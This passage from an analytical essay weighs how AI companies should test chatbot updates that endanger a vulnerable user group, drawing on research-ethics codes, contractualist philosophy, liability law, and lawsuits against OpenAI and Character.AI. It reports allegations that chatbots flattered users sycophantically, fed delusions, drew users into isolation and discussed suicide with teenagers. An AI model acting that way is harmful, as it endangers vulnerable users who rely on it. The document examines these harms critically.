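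One of these principles comes from the medical rule that patients in a trial must receive the best proven treatment, unless evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good. Uber broke the equivalent rule when it replaced a proven braking system with experimental software. The hypothetical update is at least as good as the old version for the average user but twice as dangerous for G, so the principle protects G only if the company compares the versions for each group separately.

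The other principle is adverse event reporting. Canada requires drug companies to report serious reactions that they suspect a drug caused, without waiting for proof. Meta began studying Instagram's effects on users in 2019 but kept the results secret until a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, released them in 2021. In the leaked research, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their distress at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. Such answers are grounds for suspicion, though they do not prove that Instagram caused lasting harm. Millar and Heppner suggest publishing such findings so that users can make informed choices, and halting a test when harms pass an agreed threshold.

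Millar and Heppner cite data that link Tesla's automated driving systems to 736 crashes, 17 of them fatal, between 2019 and mid-2023. Without knowing how far people drove with these systems switched on, we can't tell whether the systems were more or less dangerous than ordinary driving. The public would have the same difficulty if a chatbot company reported deaths without usage figures.

The CIOMS guidelines go further, requiring in guideline 14 that people whom research harms physically, psychologically or socially receive free treatment and, where appropriate, compensation for lost wages. If a participant dies, their dependants are entitled to compensation. Nobody has to prove negligence, and before the research begins, the sponsor must agree to pay. The Common Rule is much weaker. For studies above minimal risk, it only requires researchers to tell participants whether any compensation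 is available.

If AI companies followed guideline 14, they would bear more of the cost of learning from their users' injuries. Injured users would still have to show that the harm would not have happened without the product. The guideline covers only participants and their dependants, so it would not help a bystander such as Herzberg.

### Whether accepting terms of service is informed consent

The Common Rule sets a high standard for consent. Researchers must begin with a concise explanation of the key facts, tell people that they are taking part in research, describe the foreseeable risks, and let them leave without penalty. They may not ask anyone to give up legal rights. Millar and Heppner judge that typical user licence agreements would fall short. This is hard to dispute, because users usually accept them once, when they sign up, and neither they nor the company can know then what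 risks later versions will carry.

Refusing the terms is also harder for some people than for others. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can easily use another product. CIOMS says that people may be vulnerable if they see participation in research as their only way to obtain medical care. Some of the people who told Claude that they could not afford a professional may be in a similar position. They may agree sincerely, but they have little choice.

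In a crisis, a user may be unable to consent. CIOMS notes that the capacity to decide depends on the time, the task and the context, and that a psychiatric diagnosis does not necessarily remove it. A user who accepted the terms in good health may open the same app a year later during a psychotic episode, still able to close it but perhaps unable to understand why they should.

For conditions that come and go, such as epileptic seizures, CIOMS advises researchers to ask for people's consent while they are well. A chatbot company could similarly ask users in advance whether it may include them in tests if they later seem to be in crisis. This would miss people who never expect a crisis, but users' answers would be much better evidence of consent than a box ticked at sign-up.

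Consent is even harder to obtain if software runs the experiments. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises questions about autonomous experimentation, in which an AI system can choose which option to try on which user and adjust its choices as results come in. The paper presents the matter as urgent because large populations depend on services such as transport and health care. A user of such a system may have no fixed experimental plan to read and no obvious moment at which to agree or refuse.

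Asking permission for every small change would not help much either, since people would soon stop reading the requests. Under the CIOMS rule for using health data, researchers may sometimes rely on an opt-out if people know about it, understand it and have a genuine chance to object. They must obtain explicit consent if the risk is more than minimal or the people concerned are especially vulnerable. A company could likewise announce routine changes with an opt-out, and ask for explicit consent only before tests that alter how its chatbot responds to suicidal users.

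Companies could also consult the public about which tests are acceptable. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that transparency was the top concern in his research on social media experiments, with nearly 40% of users valuing it most. He recommends citizen juries and advisory boards. Their members could not consent on behalf of someone in crisis, but members who have been through a crisis themselves might spot dangers that a product team would overlook.

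### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and lawyer, thinks critics of the Facebook study were wrong. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she described the A/B illusion, in which people object when a company gives some users version A and others version B to learn which is better, but accept the company giving everyone version A and learning nothing.

Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and those choices may well have affected their moods. Some observers worried that friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out, and others that gloomy posts brought them down. Facebook could carry on without knowing who was right, or it could try to find out by briefly changing some people's feeds. If the experiment was wrong because it might affect people's emotions, the ordinary news feed was open to the same objection and affected far more people.

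Launching the invented update to everyone would cause about 150 extra cases of serious harm in G in a year, while a year-long trial on 1 million randomly chosen users would cause one or two. If the law required review and consent for the trial but nothing for the launch, the company would have a reason to skip the trial, leaving G worse off. The Common Rule creates this kind of incentive wherever it applies, because it counts a systematic investigation as research but not an unexamined launch. The Belmont commission recognised that research can reveal dangers in accepted routine practices.

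*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies of public attitudes, with 5,873 participants, across nine areas that included health care, self-driving cars and poverty. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director either prints it on the doctors' badges, hangs it on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than using either method for everyone without testing it. Professionals in the relevant fields tended to do the same.

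Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) offered another explanation in *The minimum mean paradox*. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 1, even though nobody objects to experimenting. In response, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked the same people about both policies and the experiment. Some still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Dislike of experiments therefore seems to be real, although a gap between averages is a poor measure of how common it is.

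These surveys cannot settle whether the dislike is justified, but Meyer's argument does not depend on them. Her comparison gives a company a good reason to prefer a careful test to an untested launch, but it does not show that the untested launch was acceptable. Lawmakers could remove the bad incentive by tightening the requirements for risky launches instead of loosening those for tests. The duty to seek review would then depend on how dangerous a change is and how many people it affects, whether or not the company plans to learn from it.

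The comparison is also most persuasive when both options are reasonable, as badges and posters are. Disabling a car's emergency brakes on a public road was not reasonable, and assigning the disabled brakes at random would not have made it so. A company often has a third choice, which is to keep the current version while it looks for a safer way to learn.

Meyer's defence of testing also assumes that the test can detect the harm. OpenAI ran an A/B test of its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and the results favoured the launch because they reflected whether users liked the model. A two-week trial of the invented update would probably record no serious harm in G with or without the update. An IRB is not allowed to approve a study that exposes people to unnecessary risk, so it would have to ask what the company could learn about G from such a trial.

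## The case from what each person could object to

Review boards and consent forms set conditions for exposing people to risk, but they don't settle how to weigh harm to one person against harm to another. The invented update would cause 150 extra cases of serious harm in G and prevent about 200 among everyone else. A utilitarian would subtract one number from the other and release the update. Contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rules out that subtraction because it holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person separately.

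Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. People may object only on their own behalf, so a thousand slight complaints do not add up to a large one. No one can reasonably object to a burden if every alternative would put a much heavier one on somebody else. The right policy is therefore usually the one that gives its worst-affected person the least to complain about.

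### The transmitter room

In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident in a television transmitter room leaves a worker called Jones suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for about 15 minutes. If they wait for the match to end, he will suffer for another hour. With enough viewers, the total disappointment would outweigh Jones's pain, but Scanlon thinks the rescuers must free him immediately, however many people are watching. Each viewer would miss only about 15 minutes of football, and nobody would experience the total disappointment.

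By contrast, Scanlon thinks a broadcaster may put up new transmission towers to improve reception, even if it can expect some workers to suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. The builders must take adequate precautions, and the workers must accept the risk.

Releasing a chatbot is more like building the towers than like leaving Jones in pain, because the company expects some injuries but cannot say who will suffer them. Contractualists therefore have to explain how this uncertainty changes a person's complaint. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, Fried (2011) argues that they cannot do so without either ruling out ordinary risky activity or letting the number of people affected count after all.

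### Three vaccines

Contractualists handle risk in two main ways. On the ex ante version, people object to their prospects beforehand, so a small chance of grave harm gives someone only a small complaint. On the ex post version, people object to how things turn out, so anyone who dies has a complaint based on the full harm of death, even if the risk was small.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante version with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them, and the doctors can produce only one vaccine.

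| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, but 1,000 known children die because of their genes | Death | Death |

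Frick argues for vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the reasoning with a child called Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Ann's expected value is 9.99 with vaccine 2 and 8 with vaccine 1. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. If a child died after vaccine 2, the doctors could tell the parents that they had done what was best for that child on the evidence they had, but they could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 children doomed under vaccine 3.

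Under the ex post version, the doctors should choose vaccine 1 and leave a million children disabled, because vaccine 2 is almost certain to leave someone with a stronger objection than any of those children would have. Most people find this hard to accept. The same reasoning would forbid air travel, a result critics call moral gridlock, because falling debris will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no passenger would lose as much by staying at home.

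The usual objection to the ex ante version is that it permits too much. Scanlon worried about a rule that lets researchers pick a few people at random for painful experiments against their will. The resulting medical advances might improve everyone's prospects, including those of the people later picked. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes Frick's answer, which is to break a policy into stages and require each stage to be justifiable to everyone at the time. The experiments fail this test at the stage when researchers force an unwilling person to take part.

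This requirement matters for AI companies because a release continues for months after launch. A company might justify the launch by pointing to everyone's prospects. But if it later sees that a particular user is becoming delusional, it can't justify carrying on by telling him that his odds were good when he signed up.

Rüger thinks the ex ante version fails even when there is only one decision to make. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which will crack and leave their occupants slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

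Now suppose the glass boxes are painted opaque, and not even the hostages know who is in the weak one. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should therefore let the person in the weak box die. Rüger objects that painting the glass should make no moral difference. He also objects that the answer depends on the number of hostages, even though that number doesn't affect how badly any individual is injured. He sees this as the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to avoid. Frick's defenders can reply that every hostage, if asked, would want you to choose this way. This is a serious reply, but it works only if the hostages know as little as you do about who is in the weak box.

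Fried sees the same weakness in the ex ante version generally. When everyone faces the same odds, the policy that is best for each person is roughly the one with the best total outcome. She also objects to treating "certain" and "uncertain" harms as different in kind, since a one-in-a-million risk of death to each of 10 million people can equally be described as about ten deaths.

However, Fried makes an exception for cases in which some people face more risk than others from the start. A product with a vulnerable group among its users is one such case. She thinks giving special weight to the people at greater risk is a real and desirable alternative to adding up in these cases, although she expects them to be fairly rare.

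### The update under each version

Suppose first that nobody can tell who belongs to G, not even its members. As far as anyone knows, the update lowers each user's yearly risk of serious harm from about 1.15 to about 1.10 per 100,000. On the ex ante version, the company may release the update because it improves everyone's prospects.

If G is identifiable, the same update raises each member's risk by 100 per 100,000 and lowers each other user's by 0.2. A member of G then has a complaint 500 times as large as anyone else's, so under the ex ante version the company must not release the update. The total still favours release, but only because other users outnumber G's members by about 666 to 1.

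The ex post version is supposed to be the stricter of the two, but it gives a more permissive answer here. Releasing the update will cause serious harm to someone in G, and withholding it will leave someone outside G to suffer serious harm that it would have prevented. If the injuries are equally grave, so are the two complaints, and Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie. The 200 then outweigh the 150, whether or not anyone can identify G.

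The ex post version is strict when most people gain only something minor. Suppose an update made a chatbot's replies warmer but made some vulnerable people seriously ill. No other user would lose anything comparable if the company kept the old version, so the complaint of those who fell ill would be decisive. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was closer to this case than to the earlier example, because the evidence in its favour was largely that users liked it.

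### Ignorance that a company could cure

The ex ante version gives a company a reason not to find out who is in G, because identifying the members would make an acceptable update unacceptable without changing the danger to anyone.

Rüger raises this problem with a variant of vaccine 3. The doctors have tested every child and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has destroyed the record of which ones. On Frick's view, the vaccine is now as acceptable as vaccine 2. Rüger thinks it is no better than before, since 1,000 children are still doomed.

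Frick discusses a similar case, in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He would allow the doctors to go ahead, because there are justifiable limits to what they must spend on finding out about each child. This reasoning excuses ignorance only when finding out would be too expensive. An AI company can compare results for teenagers and adults fairly cheaply once it knows users' ages, so it has little excuse for not doing so. Finding out which adults are becoming delusional is more intrusive, and users could reasonably object to it. If a company could have learned about G at modest expense and with modest intrusion on privacy, it should not be able to defend itself by citing the average risk.

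Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that it doesn't matter whether the victim can be named. He borrows an example in which the US government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, would lose his leg. The second would release a dust cloud over California that would kill one person with a genetic predisposition and harm no one else. As far as the government knows, each of 40 million Californians has a 1 in 40 million chance of being that person. Under Frick's version, each Californian faces only a trivial risk, so the government should spare Johnson's leg.

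Steuwer argues that the Californian with the predisposition already exists and faces certain death, so that person can object to certain death. The government can address its justification to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" without knowing a name or address. He contrasts this with a giant roulette wheel that picks one Californian at random after the government has decided, where nobody is doomed when the government decides and each person can object only to a tiny risk.

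Some members of G resemble the Californian. A teenager, or someone in a psychotic episode on the day of the launch, belongs to G whether or not the company has noticed. On Steuwer's view, these people keep their full complaint against an extra risk of 100 per 100,000. A user whose crisis begins months later, after he unexpectedly loses his job, is closer to the roulette case. Steuwer's approach therefore gives more protection to people who are vulnerable at launch than to those who become vulnerable later by chance.

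It also matters who can tell which people are at risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, credits the philosopher Alec Walen with distinguishing cases in which nobody can tell who will be harmed from cases in which the potential victims can tell but the decision-maker cannot. Chatbots often create the second kind of case. A woman who has had several manic episodes may know that she is at unusual risk, while the company sees only an account. The average of 1.10 per 100,000 does not describe her risk, and she has no reason to accept it as if it did.

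### Payment for carrying someone else's risk

Frick calls a case competitive if every option is against someone's interests, even before the outcome is known. In his example, a miner called Gareth is trapged underground. The available money can pay either for his rescue or for safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Gareth, because certain death gives him a much stronger complaint than an extra risk of 2 percentage points gives anyone else.

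The same reasoning would favour Gareth even if there were a million other miners and the safety measures would save 20,000 of them. Frick accepts that this goes too far, and that other considerations, such as people's overall wellbeing, must sometimes override what contractualism recommends. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post version could appeal to the same considerations, and that a theory that needs this much help may not be worth much by itself. On Frick's view, then, the members of G have a strong complaint, but other considerations can sometimes override it.

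A company that can identify G often does not have to choose between the two groups. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025), the philosopher Yunmeng Cai holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. In the invented example, the company could leave G on the old version and give everyone else the new one, which would prevent about 200 cases without adding any. The choice is difficult when the company cannot separate the groups, or when the people at risk are bystanders who have no account.

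Endörfer borrows a case about a bystander from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and gets nothing from air travel. Debris from a plane falls on his field, and he loses an arm. Ten million people live in similar places, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hurt. Contractualists who want to permit flying often say that airlines must take due care and compensate the injured.

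Endörfer agrees, but argues that the ex ante version cannot explain why compensation should go to the injured. Suppose that $500,000 would make up for Jeb's injury. A one-in-a-million chance of receiving $500,000 has an expected value of 50 cents, so paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents would improve their prospects as much as promising to compensate the injured. If the airlines offered everyone a dollar, anyone who cared only about expected value would prefer it. Yet it would be callous to refuse Jeb compensation after he lost his arm because he had already received a dollar.

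One reply is that people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating ten victims would cost about $5 million. He responds that contractualists may consider only what each contributor pays, not the total. But if a billion passengers shared the cost, each would pay $100 instead of half a cent, and any of them could reasonably object. The ex ante version may therefore have a better argument for compensating victims than he allows, although that argument is based on the passengers' interests rather than on Jeb's injury.

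The ex post version supports compensation more directly. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off, so the heaviest remaining burden may be that of people who would have to give up flying. The ex post version is therefore much less restrictive when victims are compensated. If $500,000 could make up for each of the 150 extra cases in G, the company would owe $75 million a year, or 75 cents per user. Giving each member of G $500 in advance would cost the same, but the injured people would get only $500 each.

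But compensation cannot justify every risk. Endörfer points out that nobody may fire a gun at strangers' legs just because he will pay for any wounds. Nor can money make up for a death. If the allegations about ChatGPT's part in the killing of Suzanne Adams are true, a payment to her estate might be just, but it would not make the risk acceptable to her. Where compensation is impossible and the harms on each side are equally grave, Endörfer would still let the number of people affected decide, as when speeding ambulances save more people than they kill. Otherwise he accepts that the activity may have to stop, and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over people's homes.

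Fried doubts that contractualists will hold to this. She imagines a poor town whose residents would refuse a toxic waste dump at any price they were likely to be offered. Forcing them to take the money would amount to adding up gains and losses across people as usual, with compensation attached, but giving every such group a veto would soon bring back gridlock. She thinks a veto may still be right in some cases, if the expected harm to the group is severe and the burden on society is manageable. Postponing one chatbot update would disrupt society far less than grounding every aircraft, so a veto for G is easier to defend than a veto for everyone under a flight path.

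A company might argue instead that G will gain from other updates, such as the one OpenAI made to GPT-5 in October 2025. Fried supports judging risks in bundles rather than one at a time, but notes that contractualists have not settled which activities a bundle should include or how long a period it should cover. If the company chose the bundle, it could probably find one that benefits G overall.

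### Whether small risks add up

The most damaging reply to contractualists is that refusing the invented update lets more people be harmed. The update would reduce the majority's risk of serious harm by only 0.2 per 100,000, but across 99,850,000 people that would spare about 200 of them from serious harm. The football case is different because however many viewers miss 15 minutes of a match, none of them suffers anything like Jones's pain.

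Francis develops this point with an example in which a lottery will select 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. On the standard ex ante view, you should save Ted, because each New Yorker faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk. Francis considers this plainly wrong, but also rejects the ex post version, because it gives a strong complaint to "someone" when no particular New Yorker faces more than a small risk.

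Francis proposes that a small risk of a grave harm should always count against the certainty of a similar harm, so enough small risks can together outweigh a certain harm. On this view, trivial harms such as headaches still cannot outweigh the certain death of a known person. But the company may release the hypothetical update even if it can identify G, because both groups' complaints concern the same kind of harm and the majority's complaints add up to more.

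The answer can change if the majority gains only entertainment. Francis roughly estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems causes 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without them. If making the systems instead killed several known people with a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. A chatbot that became more entertaining in a way that endangered an identifiable group would resemble the allergy case, although G's members face a raised risk rather than certain death.

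Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions. He judges policies by their outcomes, but lets people object to the risk they faced as well as the harm they suffered. A child whose leg is paralysed under vaccine 1 can object both to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it. A child who dies under vaccine 2 can object to the death, but faced only a small risk of it. If risk counts for enough, the first child has the stronger combined complaint, and the doctors should choose vaccine 2.

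In the invented update, Suikkanen's approach seems to favour G. An injured member of G and an injured user outside it have equal complaints about their injuries, but the member also lived with a yearly risk of 200 per 100,000, while the other user's risk was about 1 per 100,000. However, Suikkanen acknowledges that he can match whatever verdict seems right in cases like these by changing how much weight he gives to risk. He regards this flexibility as an advantage, but it is a drawback when a company is deciding what to release, because the company could choose the weight that suited it.

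Walen holds that different models of risk suit different types of cases, which may be the most useful lesson for AI. Francis cites his suggestion that people who expect to gain from a package of risks and benefits would withdraw their objections to the risks. That reasoning fits an update that improves everyone's prospects, but not one that makes an identifiable group worse off, because its members have no reason to withdraw their objections.

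Some people would defend refusing to release the update by arguing that releasing it causes harm, while withholding it only fails to prevent harm. This distinction is weaker than usual here because the company also made the current version and may be responsible for some of the harm that continues under it.

A better defence of withholding the update is to give extra weight to people who face the largest risks. The update prevents 200 cases for every 150 it adds, so withholding it would be justified if harm to G counted just over a third more than harm to others. That seems a reasonable priority for people who already face 100 times everyone else's risk. If the update prevented 900 cases instead of 200, harm to G would have to count more than six times as much, and withholding the update would be far harder to justify to the people left at risk.

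## The case for leaving it to the courts to make companies pay

Giving extra weight to G's injuries means somebody has to choose the weight. Under a fourth view, nobody has to make that choice, because the company can release what it likes but must pay for the injuries it causes.

### A price on every injury

A regulator who approves products in advance has to guess how millions of people will use them. The company knows more and can investigate at lower cost, but it has little financial reason to act on what it learns unless it is liable for the losses, which otherwise fall on other people.

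Suppose that the product causes every case in the invented example, and that courts make the company pay $500,000 for each. The old version then costs the company about $574 million a year in damages and the updated version about $549 million, so releasing the update saves it money. Leaving G on the old version would save another $75 million, so the company would spend up to that much a year on working out who belongs to G and treating them differently, without anyone ordering it to. Not knowing who is in G can benefit a company under the ex ante version of contractualism, but it loses the company money if it has to pay for every injury.

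Liability also helps bystanders, whom consent forms cannot protect. California's Supreme Court has allowed bystanders to sue the makers of defective products since 1969, so the estate of Suzanne Adams does not need to show that she ever used ChatGPT.

However, a company that could not separate the two groups would still release the update, because doing so lowers its total bill. G's risk would double, and its injured members would receive money instead of protection. Courts also value injuries unequally. American damages depend partly on lost earnings, so the death of a retired or unemployed person often costs a defendant less than the death of a well-paid one. A company that cared only about its bill would therefore protect high earners first.

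### Negligence, defects and the cheapest precaution

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If leaving G on the old version cost $10 million a year and prevented $75 million of harm, a company that didn't bother would be negligent. If it cost $100 million, the company would not be negligent, and the 150 additional victims would get nothing. Under a negligence rule, then, victims bear the cost of any injury that was too expensive to prevent.

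Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule for defective products in 1963. Defenders of the rule argue that a manufacturer can spread the cost across all its customers by including it in the price.

Even under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. California courts can find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The second test can overlook harm to a small group, just as an average can, because an update that lowers total harm may well pass even if it raises that group's risk. An injured member of such a group would do better to argue that the version the company had just replaced was a safer available design.

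In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a chatbot feeds delusions, that is almost certainly the company, because it can retrain one model, whereas each deluded user would have to recognise his own delusion. For bad tax advice, it may be the user, who can ask an accountant before filing a large return. Parents can supervise a teenager to some extent, but they usually can't see the conversations and can never change the model.

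### The suits against OpenAI

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discussed suicide with him for months while discouraging him from turning to his family. In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the product for self-harm.

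The argument from the terms of use is the weakest. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI classified its app as suitable from age 12 or 13, so it could expect teenagers to use it, some without asking a parent. The argument from his history is more serious because it bears on whether he would have died anyway, but it does not settle what OpenAI owed him.

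California has grouped many of the private suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other lawyers when it added four on 14 October 2026, which it expects to join the proceeding. Its press release describes three of the new cases (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. In the other two cases, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversations made them psychotic. If a jury believed the account of Habib's death, that would undermine the reply that ChatGPT merely reaches people who were already in danger. But lawyers choose their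 clients, so these cases can't show how common such deaths are.

Another suit concerns Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt during a manic episode in 2025. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports his claim that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication, and that it used the information to draw him in further instead of steering him towards professional help. The suit also relies on OpenAI's internal research, which allegedly identified a risk that ChatGPT could worsen loneliness and isolation. Liability may therefore lead companies to do less research on how their products affect vulnerable users, because users who sue can cite the findings as evidence.

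State governments have sued too. Florida was the first, in June 2026. According to So, it claims that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite knowing of significant safety risks. The attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints carry less weight than eight separate investigations would. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the suits cite the break-in at Hugging Face.

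These are allegations, and as of mid-October 2026 the courts of nine states had yet to consider many of them. Those courts may also disagree with each other. Liability works best as an incentive when a company can predict how much it will have to pay for an injury, and so far OpenAI can hardly predict that.

### Proof, delay and harms nobody sues over

An American civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If G's original 150 cases would have happened without the product, and the update alone caused the other 150, a claimant with only these statistics has exactly a 50% chance of being one of the company's victims. That isn't enough, so all 150 real victims would lose. If the update had caused 151 cases, all 301 claimants could win, and the company would pay for about twice the harm it did.

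Conversations with a chatbot leave a written record, so claimants usually have more than statistics. A transcript can show a chatbot endorsing a delusion the day before someone acted on it. But it can't show what that person would have done otherwise, and each side can cite different parts of it, as in the Raine case. Studies of whole populations can help establish whether chatbots cause such harms in general, but they rarely settle whether a chatbot caused a particular person's harm.

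Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. The San Francisco cases concern the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. A verdict could still influence later models, because companies reuse methods and want to avoid paying damages again, but it would come too late for people hurt by the versions released in the meantime.

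Many injuries never reach a court. Someone who spends two months in a delusion, loses a few friends and recovers may have a claim worth less than the cost of pursuing it. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have reason to prefer cases involving deaths and lasting injuries. Suing can also be humiliating, because the person may have to hand over medical records and the conversations they least want anyone to read. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's family for a list of people who attended his memorial service.

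Class actions are the usual remedy when many people each suffer a small loss. A proposed class action filed on 13 October 2026 on behalf of a mother and her two children concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data. Class actions suit a uniform practice such as data collection better than psychological crises, which differ from person to person. A state can also sue over deceptive safety claims without proving how each user was hurt, although any penalties it wins may go to the state instead of the people harmed.

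### From lawsuit to auction at Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and share them with other users. Former Google researchers founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

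In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claims for negligence and product liability, without deciding whether they were true. Wondrasek's *Character.AI Lawsuits 2026* treats the ruling as the basis for later cases. In September 2025, families filed three more complaints against Character Technologies and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

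Later that year, while the families' suits were pending and before any jury had reached a verdict, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and lawmakers were also pressing the company, so the suits may not have been the only reason, but the threat of having to pay probably helped.

Google and Character Technologies agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle suits over injuries to under-age users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The filings did not disclose what the families would receive. Jones reports that Garcia's suit over her son's death formally ended in October 2026. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death, and other companies learned little about what such a death might cost them.

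On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

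The lawsuits were not the main reason Character.AI failed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the company's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed its legal costs in part but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without them.

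The auction took place in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The court must still approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

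### Where the injured stand in the queue

The two bids total just under $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before the bankruptcy lawyers and bankers take their fees. Under American law, lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by debts with special priority, such as some unpaid wages and taxes. People with injury claims normally rank below all of these, among the unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains in proportion to what each is owed. Congress could give people injured by defective products special priority, as it already has for people injured by drunk drivers.

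If Character Technologies still owed a family part of a settlement when it filed for bankruptcy, that family would ordinarily be an unsecured creditor too. Someone with an undecided claim is worse off, because bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits and the claimant may have to prove the claim against a company that is shutting down. The families who settled in January at least had Google as a second defendant. Kentucky took a similar precaution in its Attorney General's *Complaint*, which names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, alongside the company.

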